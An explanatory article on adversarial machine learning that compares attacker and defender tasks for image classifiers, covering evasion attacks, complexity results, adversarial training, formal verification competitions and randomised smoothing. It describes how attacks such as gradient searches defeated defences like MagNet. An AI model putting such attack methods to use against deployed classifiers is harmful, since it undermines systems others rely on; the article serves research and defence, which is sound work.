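# The defender's predictability problem in adversarial machine learning

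## What attacker and defender each need to know about a model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine learning systems learn from data, and of defences against them. In an evasion attack, the attacker does not change the trained model but prepares an input, such as an image, an email or a program file, that the model will get wrong. In its taxonomy of the field, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces early cases to 1988 and, for spam filters, to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute such inputs for neural networks. Stronger attacks have since broken many published defences.

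One explanation for this record is that a defender needs to know more about the model than an attacker does. A defender has to know how the model behaves on every input an attacker might send, while an attacker only needs to know how it behaves in one small region of inputs that contains an error worth causing. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters.

### The model and its inputs

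A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Mathematically, it is a function h that takes an input x and returns a label h(x). *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, describes how such a model is trained and tested. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters to reduce the difference between its labels and those attached to a set of training examples, and the developer then measures accuracy on a separate test set. After that, the parameters usually stay fixed, and the model returns a label for any input in the right format. The set of all such inputs is the input domain.

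A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high is a list of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each number has 256 possible levels, so there are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, different images. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in this format, has a test set of 10,000. A computer that had checked 10¹⁸ images a second since the beginning of the universe would have checked roughly 10³⁵ by now.

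Most possible images are coloured static, and it doesn't matter what label a classifier gives them. The error set (all inputs on which the model's output is wrong) is therefore clearly defined only once someone has decided which inputs have a right answer. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) call the inputs that a model should classify correctly "legal inputs", and note that they often far outnumber the test set.

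A high test score is weak evidence about the error set because, as Papernot and colleagues explain, the standard guarantees of learning theory concern the expected loss, which is the average error weighted by how often each input occurs. A model can be wrong about most inputs in regions that ordinary data rarely reach and still score well. It can even score 100 per cent while making many mistakes on inputs of probability zero. An attacker does not have to draw inputs from ordinary data or vary them. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that someone who has found a single mistake can send the same input every time they use the system. An error that would occur once in a million ordinary photographs can then make up all of one user's traffic.

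### Inputs designed to fail

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. An earlier, narrower definition in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) covered only inputs made by applying "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" to examples from a dataset. In the paper's best-known case, adding noise too faint for a person to notice made a model label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Such cases were startling because people commonly expected a network to keep giving the correct class a high probability within a small enough radius of a training image, as *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) explains.

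By 2018 Goodfellow preferred the broader definition, which does not require a small change or even an original image. He counts his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, taken to confuse a vision model, as an adversarial example. An adversarial example may also fail to fool the model. If it had to succeed, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100 per cent, and there would be no point in measuring it.

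Most research nonetheless limits the attacker to a perturbation budget (ε), the largest change allowed under a stated measure of distance. Suppose the budget is 8 levels for each of the ship image's 3,072 values. If no value lies within 8 levels of either end of the scale, each has 17 options, and about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images lie within the budget. These are a tiny fraction of the input domain, but still far too many to list.

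Goodfellow justifies the budget ε, which limits how much an attack can change an image, as a way to get labels for attack images. This is a more practical reason than the one often given, that the budget keeps the change invisible. Scoring a model on images outside the dataset requires their correct labels, and asking people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If ε is small enough that a picture of a ship still shows a ship, the altered image can keep the original's label. He would therefore make ε as large as possible without changing the image's true class. He describes this setup as a toy game for basic research, with little bearing on most practical security problems.

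A budget is one part of a threat model, which Papernot and Goodfellow define in *Breaking things is easy* as a formal set of assumptions about an attacker's capabilities and goals. An untargeted attacker wants the model to give the ship any label other than "ship", while a targeted attacker wants a particular wrong label, such as "aeroplane". The difference matters for a face recognition lock, for example, because an intruder gets in only if the model mistakes them for someone with access.

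A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the target model. NIST's definition includes knowledge of the training data and the architecture, and it also covers adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, which may be only a label such as "ship" or a probability for each class. Anything in between is called gray-box. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" loosely and often don't say how much access they mean. He also points out that it matters who moves first. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. White-box studies assume that the defender commits to a model first and the attacker then looks for its weak points.

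### "There exists" and "for all"

The two tasks can now be written down exactly. Let y be the correct label of x, here "ship", and let d(x, x′) be the largest change in any single value between the images x and x′. The attacker wants this to be true:

there exists an x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and h(x′) ≠ y.

The defender wants this:

for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, h(x′) = y.

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) expresses the attacker's side as the set of all inputs within ε of x that the model gets wrong. An attack is possible if this set has any members. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) expresses the defender's side in its definition of robustness on x.

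Exactly one of the two statements is true for any given image, but the defender's is harder to prove. The attacker needs only one altered ship that the model misclassifies, and anyone can confirm it by running the model once. The defender's statement covers all 10³⁷⁸⁰ images, so ten thousand successful tests don't prove it. Goodfellow and Papernot explain this in terms of bounds. Tests that find n failures show that there are at least n, whereas security requires confidence that there are at most n. To get that confidence, a defender needs an argument that covers whole regions of inputs at once.

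Such arguments usually aim at local robustness, the property that the model's output stays the same for every input within ε of a given one. A certificate is a proof that the property holds for that input, or a statement, with a known probability of error, that it does. The unchanged output can still be wrong. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) distinguishes a model that labels x correctly and keeps that label throughout the region from one that matches the truth at every point in the region. These differ when ε is large enough that some of the altered ships really have become something else.

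So far the statement concerns one photograph, but the defender needs it to hold around every legitimate x, including photographs that nobody has taken yet, and Goodfellow and Papernot see no way to list those. An attacker can often choose which x to start from. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) uses "global robustness" to mean that the local property holds at every point in the input domain. *CAMUS* (2019) describes verifying this kind of global property as intractable and gives that as the reason research had kept to the local one.

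No useful classifier that outputs labels is robust at every input. Suppose we turn a photograph of a ship into one of a frog by changing one pixel value by one level at a time. If the model labels both photographs correctly, its label must change somewhere along the way between two almost identical images. A comprehensive guarantee, meaning a justified claim about every input in a stated set, therefore has to start with a sensible choice of set.

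A defender can also settle for less than certainty. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) uses robust risk, the probability that a model makes a mistake on a randomly drawn input or on any allowed perturbation of it. This measure considers the worst perturbation of each input, then averages across inputs. A low robust risk is an achievement, but it still leaves some inputs exposed, and an attacker who can choose the input will look for those.

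An attacker sometimes has to satisfy a "for all" condition as well as a "there exists", for example when one patch of pixels must work on every photograph. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, sorts security questions by their pattern of quantifiers. Certifying robustness takes a single "for all" over inputs. A backdoor is a weakness planted through the training data that makes a fixed patch of pixels force a chosen class. Asking whether a model has one takes both quantifiers, because the question is whether there exists a patch such that, for all images carrying it, the model returns that class.

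### Two senses of prediction

The attacker and the defender both try to predict the model, but they start from opposite ends. The defender starts with an input and tries to predict whether the output will be right. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses the word in this sense, defining predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate indicators of a system's validity. Its opening illustration compares six self-driving systems that all perform validly in 62.5 per cent of cases on average. They are not equally predictable, because some of them fail in a pattern that a person could learn and avoid.

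The attacker starts with an output and looks for an input that produces it. For the ship, that means finding a combination of small changes that makes the model output "aeroplane" or any other wrong label. The attacker does not need to understand how the model treats frogs, or even other ships.

This narrower task is feasible when the model behaves regularly close to x. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces plots of a network trained on CIFAR-10, each showing a small neighbourhood of a randomly chosen image. One axis is the direction a gradient-based attack would take, and the other is a random direction perpendicular to it. The boundary between labels is nearly straight in these plots. Each plot is only a two-dimensional slice of a 3,072-dimensional space, so the plots support the idea of regular behaviour but don't prove it. Where the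 model does behave regularly, an attacker can find the direction of the boundary by measuring how the output responds to slight changes in the input.

Some regions of a model's input domain are more useful to an attacker than others. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) demonstrates this with a tiny network that has two inputs. With the first input held at 1, moving the second from 0.37 to 0.43 changes the output greatly, because the two points lie beside a spike in the network's derivative. In much of the rest of the domain, a change this small has no such effect, and an attacker can use the derivative to find the regions where it does.

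The attacker here relies on being able to predict how a model will respond to inputs in one small region. This can be called local predictability, though the term is not established. Researchers usually write about existential and universal claims, or about worst-case robustness.

### From an error to an attack

A misclassified image near the ship is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can find it. Suppose that one in 10¹⁰⁰ of the 10³⁷⁸⁰ images within the budget is misclassified. There would be 10³⁶⁸⁰ errors close to the ship, but a person trying images at random would never find one. The proportion is invented, but the situation is realistic. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) concludes that the number of random samples needed to find even one change that alters the label grows exponentially with the number of input values. Goodfellow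 argues that, of two models with the same volume of errors, the more secure is the one whose errors are harder to find or worth less to the person who finds them.

How serious the defender's problem is therefore depends on four questions, each of which matters only if the attacker has got past the one before:

1. Is there an error within reach of an ordinary input?
2. Can an attacker locate it?
3. Can the attacker do so without seeing inside the model?
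4. Can a machine carry out the search cheaply, without an expert to guide it?

Some researchers think attacking is inherently easier and expect the attacker to have the advantage. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) argue in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* that a defence requires good outputs for every possible input, while most models work well on only a tiny part of them. Theorems about how much computation verification requires give this view some support. Others hold that defenders can obtain guarantees for a stated set of inputs. NIST lists certified methods and formal verification among the most promising mitigations, though they reduce accuracy or require more computation. A third view is that real attackers face harder conditions than the theory assumes. Raff, Benaroch and Farris suggest in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*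 that other system design choices could remove much of the risk without a robust model.

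## The view that attacking is inherently easier than defending

Ben Rubinstein, a professor at the University of Melbourne, compares securing a machine learning system to defending a castle. In the Future of Life Institute's *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning*, he says that an attacker "only needs to succeed at one point", while the defender has to succeed at every point. The same is true of almost all security problems, and defenders still succeed at some of them. Anyone who thinks attackers have a built-in advantage in machine learning therefore needs reasons specific to machine learning.

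### Every possible input

In February 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot gave two reasons for thinking that attacking is easier than defending: a defence must produce good outputs for every possible input, and nobody has a good theory of what attackers will find. An attacker usually looks for an adversarial example by solving an optimisation problem, such as finding the smallest change to a photograph of a ship that alters its label. For a neural network, this problem is non-linear and non-convex, so a search can run into many separate peaks and valleys. Mathematicians have few tools for describing the solutions to such problems, which makes it hard to prove that a defence rules out a whole set of them. The attacker doesn't need a theory and can run the search and check the result.

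Without proofs, defenders blocked the attacks they knew about, which Goodfellow and Papernot compare to whack-a-mole. In adversarial training, for example, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to give each one the same label as the original input. To save computing time, developers usually generated these examples in a single step. The trained models usually resisted new single-step examples, but attacks that took many small steps usually fooled them. Some other defences only hid the information that attackers use to find adversarial examples, without correcting the model's errors.

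In June 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot explained why good test results could not show that a system is secure. Tests give only a lower bound on the number of failures, but security needs an upper bound. Establishing an upper bound requires verification, by which they mean a convincing case that a system will behave well across a very wide range of situations. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

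This problem gets worse as defences improve. When a model breaks easily, a few tests can show that it is insecure. If a better model passes every test, the lower bound on its errors is zero, and the developer has learned little about the errors that remain. Verification was far behind at the time. The first system to verify that a neural network's label stays constant around an input, published in 2010, worked only on networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. A later system handled much larger networks by assuming, among other things, that only some units matter for each input, so an attacker could evade it by manipulating the others.

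Goodfellow and Papernot also pointed to cryptography as a field in which the defender seems to have the advantage. Given reasonable assumptions, such as a correct implementation, a sender can reliably send a message that an attacker cannot decrypt. This claim covers every possible attempt at decryption, so a defender can succeed in some fields even when the defense must withstand every attack. Cryptographers, however, design their functions so that breaking them would require solving a problem they believe to be infeasible. Nobody designs a trained image classifier this way, and nobody has a formal definition of, for example, a ship to check it against. As an example of the attacker having the advantage, Goodfellow and Papernot noted that it is much easier to build a nuclear bomb than a city that can withstand one. They did not claim to know which case machine learning resembles.

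### Whether robust learning needs more data

One proposed explanation is that attackers may benefit from "inherent statistical difficulties" in predicting the right answer for new inputs. If a robust model needed far more training data than an ordinary one, defenders might never catch up.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, largely remove this worry for one standard theoretical setting. They ask how many examples are enough to achieve a low robust risk, whatever the distribution of the data and whatever changes the attacker may make. The answer depends on d, the VC dimension, which measures how rich a family of classifiers is. Suppose some classifier in the family makes no errors even under attack. Then a number of examples proportional to

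(d + log(1/δ)) / r

is enough to achieve a robust risk of at most r with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to a constant factor, this is the number that ordinary learning needs when there is no attacker. Earlier bounds could grow exponentially with d.

The method trains many robust models, each on a random selection of about half the examples, and takes a majority vote. The vote matters because a single model from the family can fail to learn robustly at all, even when the combination succeeds.

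The result concerns the worst case over all data distributions. Hanneke and Shaeiri acknowledge that earlier work showed robust learning needs more data for particular distributions, and that adversarially trained networks often do much worse on new data than on their training data. The method assumes access to a procedure that finds the most robust classifier in the family for any set of examples. The result does not cover how much computation this procedure needs, which is the basis of the most explicit theoretical case for the attacker's advantage.

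### How hard each task is for a computer

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) argue that defences keep failing because attackers and defenders must solve different kinds of mathematical problem. They compare these problems using complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

Complexity theorists call a question tractable if some algorithm always answers it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. Running a trained network on an image is tractable. The class NP contains yes-or-no questions for which anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard, such as whether a large sudoku grid has a solution. The class coNP contains the reverse questions, such as whether a grid has no solution. A completed grid would disprove that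 claim, but there may be no short proof when it is true.

The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most researchers believe that no such method exists. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as these.

Marro and Lombardi study ReLU networks, which use only addition, multiplication by constants and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether an adversarial example exists within ε of a given input. It is easy to see that the question belongs to NP: anyone who receives an altered ship can measure the change and run the network. To show that it is among the hardest questions in NP, they turn a known NP-complete problem, 3SAT, into an attack. 3SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as:

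(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c).

They build a network that computes the formula, with one input value for each variable. We can think of these values as the brightness of three pixels, from 0 to 1. Every pixel in the original image is at 0.5, and the budget ε is also 0.5, so the attacker can set each pixel to any brightness. A pixel above 0.5 stands for "true", and any other stands for "false". The network labels the original image 0. It labels any other image 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false.

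Setting a to 0.9 and the other two pixels to 0.1 makes this formula true and so changes the label. In general, an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A computer can easily try all eight combinations of three variables, but each extra variable doubles the number of combinations.

Local robustness is the claim that no adversarial example exists, so deciding whether it holds is coNP-complete. An algorithm that always correctly decides whether an adversarial example exists also decides whether the network is robust. One altered image that fools the network proves that an attack exists, but unless NP = coNP, no method can supply a short, easily checked proof of robustness for every robust network.

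A wider gap appears when the defender still has to find the model. Let θ stand for the network's parameters. The attacker faces a finished model and still needs only one x′ within ε that changes the label. The defender is looking for parameters that make the following true:

there exists a θ such that, for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, h_θ(x′) = h_θ(x).

In the defender's search, checking even one candidate θ means checking every allowed x′. Questions with this "there exists, such that for all" pattern form the class Σ₂ᵖ, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Theorists conjecture that the levels of this hierarchy are distinct. If so, even a computer that could answer any NP question in one step could not quickly solve the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ.

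Marro and Lombardi prove that finding robust parameters is Σ₂-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in the class Σ₂, even when the network has to be robust at only one input. In their proof, the defender sets some of a formula's variables through the network's parameters, and the attacker sets the rest through the input's pixels. The defender wins by choosing values that leave the attacker no way to make the formula true. This resembles a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker sees the move before replying.

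### From the worst case to ordinary networks

These worst-case theorems show that no fast method works for every network, if the standard conjectures hold, but they don't show that typical networks are hard to defend. Marro and Lombardi chose networks that encode formulas, without considering how likely training is to produce such networks. They still expect the gap to matter in practice, partly by analogy with "there exists, such that for all" formulas, which are much harder for existing software to solve than ordinary 3SAT problems.

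The theorem about training also depends on restricting the parameters to a stated valid set, and in the proof each must be 0 or 1. Marro and Lombardi do not require the resulting model to be accurate. Without the restriction, the defender of an ordinary network could set all the weights in the last layer to zero. The network would then give every image the same label, making it perfectly robust but useless. Real defenders can't do this because they need an accurate model, so their problem may well be just as hard, but the theorem does not prove that it is.

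Attacking is also NP-complete, yet attackers routinely succeed, so worst-case hardness cannot by itself explain why defenders fail.

Marro and Lombardi's own experiment shows that the difficulty of finding an optimal attack does little to stop attackers. They measured the distance from an image to the decision boundary, meaning the smallest change that alters the label. An exact solver called MIPVerify can find this distance and prove that no smaller change works. A heuristic attack is faster but may find a larger change than necessary. They ran seven heuristic methods, one of which only added random noise, and kept the smallest successful change. The tests covered 18 small networks and about 2,250 images from each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits).

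The pool overestimated the true distance by an average of 4.65 per cent on MNIST and 2.04 per cent on CIFAR-10 with the faster of two settings, and by 4.09 and 2.21 per cent with the slower one. The faster attacks took about eight hours on a single desktop computer, while the slower attacks, the exact solver and the trial runs together used about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster. Although the solver had up to two hours for its main run on an image, it failed to find the exact distance in an average of 12 per cent of cases for MNIST and 16 per cent for CIFAR-10.

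For these networks, finding a nearly optimal attack took much less computation than proving that no better one existed. This supports the attacker's advantage more directly than the theorems do, but the networks had only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and those trained on CIFAR-10 labelled between 32 and 56 per cent of ordinary images correctly. The averages also leave out the cases that the solver could not finish, where the heuristic attacks may have done worse. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, the faster attacks overestimated the distance by 9.5 per cent.

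The same finding is useful to defenders. The error was so regular that a defender could run the attacks, correct for the usual overestimate and get a good estimate of how far an input lies from the boundary, though this would not certify the distance.

Marro and Lombardi mention other advantages for attackers, for which they have no formal theory. An attacker can query the target model before attacking, and can concentrate on one input while the defender has to cover a large part of the input domain. MagNet, a defence from 2017, relied on a model of what genuine images look like. Carlini and Wagner defeated it by searching for images that changed the classifier's label and that MagNet accepted as genuine. MagNet's model had to be accurate wherever an attacker might look, and errors in a few places were enough for the attack to succeed.

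### When the defender moves last

The theorem about training covers only defenders who fix the model in advance. Marro and Lombardi show that the asymmetry can reverse if the defender acts at inference time, when the model is in use. Their proof-of-concept defence, Counter-Attack, leaves the model as it is and runs an exact attack on every input. If the attack finds an image within ε of the input that gets a different label, Counter-Attack flags the input. The system can then reject the input or pass it to a person or a slower, more robust model. If the attack finds no such image, the system returns the model's label.

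Suppose an attacker changes the photograph of the ship by no more than ε and the model now labels it "frog". The original photograph, which the model labels "ship", is within ε of the altered one, so the check will find a nearby image with a different label and flag the attack. This works for every attack within ε, whatever the model.

To get an unflagged error, the attacker must find an image x′ that differs from the ship image by more than ε and that the model labels wrongly. The model must also give the same label to every image within ε of x′. This is the "there exists, such that for all" problem, which Marro and Lombardi prove to be Σ₂-complete. The defender must solve an NP-hard problem for each input.

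Whoever moves first is at a mathematical disadvantage, and in most white-box studies that is the defender. A defender who trains and publishes a model has to prepare for every possible reply. Counter-Attack makes the attacker's problem harder because the attacker has to commit to an input before the defender replies.

This protection requires an exact attack for every prediction, and the experiments show that these attacks can be slow even for tiny networks. The system also flags legitimate inputs that lie within ε of a boundary. If the model is not robust anywhere, the system flags every input. An attacker who only wants the system to reject a legitimate photograph can still succeed, since the guarantee doesn't count a flag as an error.

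Replacing the exact attack with a heuristic one saves time but gives up the guarantee, because a failed search does not prove the model is robust. The Σ₂ result is also worst-case and applies only beyond the radius ε. Marro and Lombardi expect attacks to be easy in practice when the attacker's budget is much larger than ε.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, also find that moving last can help. They study generative tasks, in which an input can have many valid answers, and construct some that favour a defender who does extra work after seeing the attack. In one of these tasks, a defender who trains on about a million samples and draws about a thousand more after seeing the attack can withstand attackers with about a million samples. Any model trained on a million samples and published in advance fails against attackers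 with roughly a thousand, if we ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

The proof relies on several advanced cryptographic assumptions and on tasks constructed for it, but it is a formal counterpart to experiments in which reasoning models became more robust when they used more computation on each query.

### Cryptographic hardness on both sides

Cryptography depends on problems that are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst ones, so results based on it avoid one weakness of Marro and Lombardi's theorems. However, these cryptography-based results apply to specially constructed tasks.

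Some of these results favour the attacker. Marro and Lombardi describe a 2019 paper by Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan that extended earlier work by Bubeck and colleagues. The 2019 paper presents classification tasks on which learning a model with 99 per cent robust accuracy is as hard as Learning Parity with Noise, the problem of finding a secret string of bits from many equations about them, some of which are wrong. Cryptographers believe this problem is infeasible at large sizes and have built encryption schemes on that belief. A defender who could efficiently learn a robust model for these tasks could also solve Learning Parity with Noise.

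*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg et al., 2019) shows that computational hardness can protect the defender instead. The paper gives a task and a classifier for which adversarial examples exist within a small budget. An attacker with unlimited computing power can find them, but a polynomial-time attacker cannot without breaking standard cryptographic assumptions. As Marro and Lombardi explain, the method requires each input to carry a valid cryptographic signature, which an attacker would have to forge.

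This shows that a small change to an ordinary input can cause an error that no realistic attacker could find. The construction does not protect ordinary image classifiers, because photographs carry no such signature. Garg and colleagues also prove that a task can have this kind of protection only if some problems in NP are hard on average.

Gluch and colleagues compare the computing resources of attackers and defenders within a single framework. They prove that every classification task that is learnable with a certain amount of computation has an attack, a defence, or both. The attack fools every defender with much less computing power than the attacker, using inputs that the defender cannot tell from natural ones. The defence withstands every attacker with much less computing power than the defender, either by answering correctly or by detecting the attack. "Much less" means less than about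 the square root, so an attack that uses a trillion units of computation would fool defenders with fewer than about a million.

The two halves of the theorem are nearly symmetrical, and neither the attacker nor the defender has an automatic advantage. The theorem doesn't establish which half applies to recognising ships, and it implies little about contests between opponents with similar resources.

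### How researchers judge attacks and defences

The belief that attacking is easier rests at least as much on experience as on theory. Marro and Lombardi list defences that later attacks defeated, including defensive distillation, several detectors of adversarial examples and combinations of weak defences. They argue that their theorems help explain these failures.

Another possible cause, raised by Zhang (2026) in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, is that researchers judge attack and defence papers by different standards. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and datasets, withstand attackers who adapt to it, and keep the model accurate and efficient. Zhang writes that "defensive claims are implicitly universal, whereas attack claims need only be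 existential," which is the same asymmetry as in the mathematical problem.

Zhang collected the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a separate group of surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1. The ratio of attack to defence papers was 2.10 to 1 in security venues and 1.12 to 1 in AI venues.

These figures depend heavily on which reviews are in the sample. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while a review of certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Zhang acknowledges that the counts reflect how reviewers present the field rather than its total output. Companies may also keep working defences secret, so the published record would make defence look weaker than it is.

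The difference in standards probably explains some of the record, because "broken" can describe very different results. A defence that reduces an attacker's success rate from 90 to 20 per cent has failed by a universal standard, even though it stops most attacks. An attack that works only under generous assumptions still counts as a success. Zhang cites a review of black-box attacks that found recurring problems, including cherry-picked threat models and tests against weak opponents.

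But this universal standard cannot account for defences that failed on most inputs. According to Goodfellow and Papernot, iterative attacks usually fooled models trained against single-step attacks. The standard also has a practical justification, since an attacker who finds one reliable error can use it repeatedly. Zhang's counts of papers don't include how often each broken defence failed or how much work each attack took. Researchers would need to compare both to separate the effect of the standard from a real advantage for attackers.

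## The view that defenders can obtain guarantees

Defenders who want guarantees choose a property that would defeat a particular kind of attack, such as that no change of up to ε alters the label, and try to prove that the model has this property on the inputs that matter. They don't try to learn how the model behaves on every possible input. A proof can cover all 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions of a ship photograph without anyone running the model on them, just as algebra can show that x² + 1 is positive for every real number x without testing each one.

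In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) call such guarantees essential for certifying neural networks in fields such as robotics and cybersecurity. Formal verification and randomised smoothing can both provide them. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, makes models more robust but doesn't guarantee their robustness.

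### Adversarial training

In ordinary training, a developer adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the average loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(θ, x′, y) ].

E is the average over training examples x and their labels y. Madry and colleagues made this min-max objective standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). The attacker solves the inner "max" by finding the altered ship with the highest loss, and the defender solves the outer "min" by choosing parameters that keep this loss low.

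An exact solution to the inner problem would be a certificate, because if the highest possible loss is low enough, the model must label every altered image of the ship correctly. In practice, the training program searches for the highest loss. It starts at or near the original image, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, moves any value that has gone past ε back to the limit, and repeats. The loss has many peaks, and the search can stop at a low one, so the true maximum may be higher than any loss it finds.

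Tests of the finished model have the same weakness, since a better attack can only lower the score. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack, on every model so that results are comparable. Its 2020 ranking for CIFAR-10 let attacks change each pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 steps (written as 8/255). A network with ordinary training labelled 94.78 per cent of the unaltered test images correctly and 0.00 per cent of the attacked ones. Madry and colleagues' model scored 87.14 and 44.04 per cent. Three other published defences kept less than 0.3 per cent of their accuracy under attack.

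The model at the top of that ranking scored 65.88 per cent under AutoAttack, but its developers had already lowered the score to 65.87 per cent with their own attack, a difference of one image out of 10,000. Neither figure shows how many more images the model would misclassify under a better attack.

### Carrying bounds through a network

Formal verification replaces the search for a bad input with a calculation that covers the whole region. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how it works. Let x₁ and x₂ be the changes to two pixels of the ship photograph, measured in units of ε, so that each lies between −1 and 1. The neurons compute

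a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and the output is m = 2.5 − a − b, the score for "ship" minus the score for "frog". The network labels the image a ship whenever m is positive. A certificate has to show that m stays positive for every allowed x₁ and x₂.

The simplest method passes a range through each layer. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so a and b each lie between 0 and 2, and m is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove that m is always positive. The bound is too pessimistic because a reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, while b reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1, so they can't both be 2 at once.

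A better method, linear bound propagation, keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Between −2 and 2, the function max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 2)/2. Therefore

a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and b ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2.

Adding these cancels x₂ and leaves a + b ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. Now m is at least −0.5, which is closer but still not a proof.

Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, then a is 0 and b is at most 2, so m is at least 0.5 and this case needs no more work. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, a equals x₁ + x₂ exactly, but the bound on b is still loose and m could be as low as −0.5. The verifier therefore splits this case again by the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, b is 0 and a is at most 2. If it is positive, a + b equals 2x₁, which is also at most 2. In all three cases m is at least 0.5,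 so no allowed change to the image can change its label from ship to frog.

Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with a thousand undecided neurons could have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases. Good bounds avoid most of this work, because a neuron whose input is always positive or always negative within the region needs no split, and a verifier can drop a case once its bound is tight enough to prove the property there. The difficulty also depends on how the network is written. Relusplitter, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, rewrites networks so that they compute exactly the same function but have more undecided neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

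### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Thirteen tools entered the competition, whose main track contained 3,373 problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools used linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

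The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and sorts photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 classes. This is a large advance on the first verifier, from 2010. The winner proved all 18 VGG-16 properties, which ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. These 18 successes are weak evidence of how often a proof is possible on other images.

The type of network matters as much as its size. Two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each were much harder to verify. The winner proved 123 of 200 properties at a budget of 1/255, although the organisers had left out the easiest ones. For traffic-sign networks whose weights were mostly restricted to +1 and −1, no tool proved any property, and the winner found counterexamples to 36 of 45.

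The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Building a competitive verifier no longer seems to take years of specialist programming, though Vibecheck reuses techniques developed by other researchers.

Verifiers can themselves have bugs. The winner gave one wrong answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers across the main track. A tool called ACT, which finished tenth overall and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, reported proofs of all 200 of the transformer properties. These proofs may be correct, but a false one would probably have gone undetected, because the benchmark's creators had removed images with known adversarial examples. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that another program can check.

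Many verification methods also assume exact real arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its calculations. If an image lies extremely close to a decision boundary, rounding can make the network give it a different label from the one in the proof.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the inside of a network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and labels each copy with an ordinary network. The system's answer is the label the network gives most often.

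A small change to the original image can't have much effect on this vote, because the noisy copies of the original and of the altered image overlap heavily. Let pA be the probability of the most common label and pB that of the next most common. No change shorter than the following radius can alter the answer:

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

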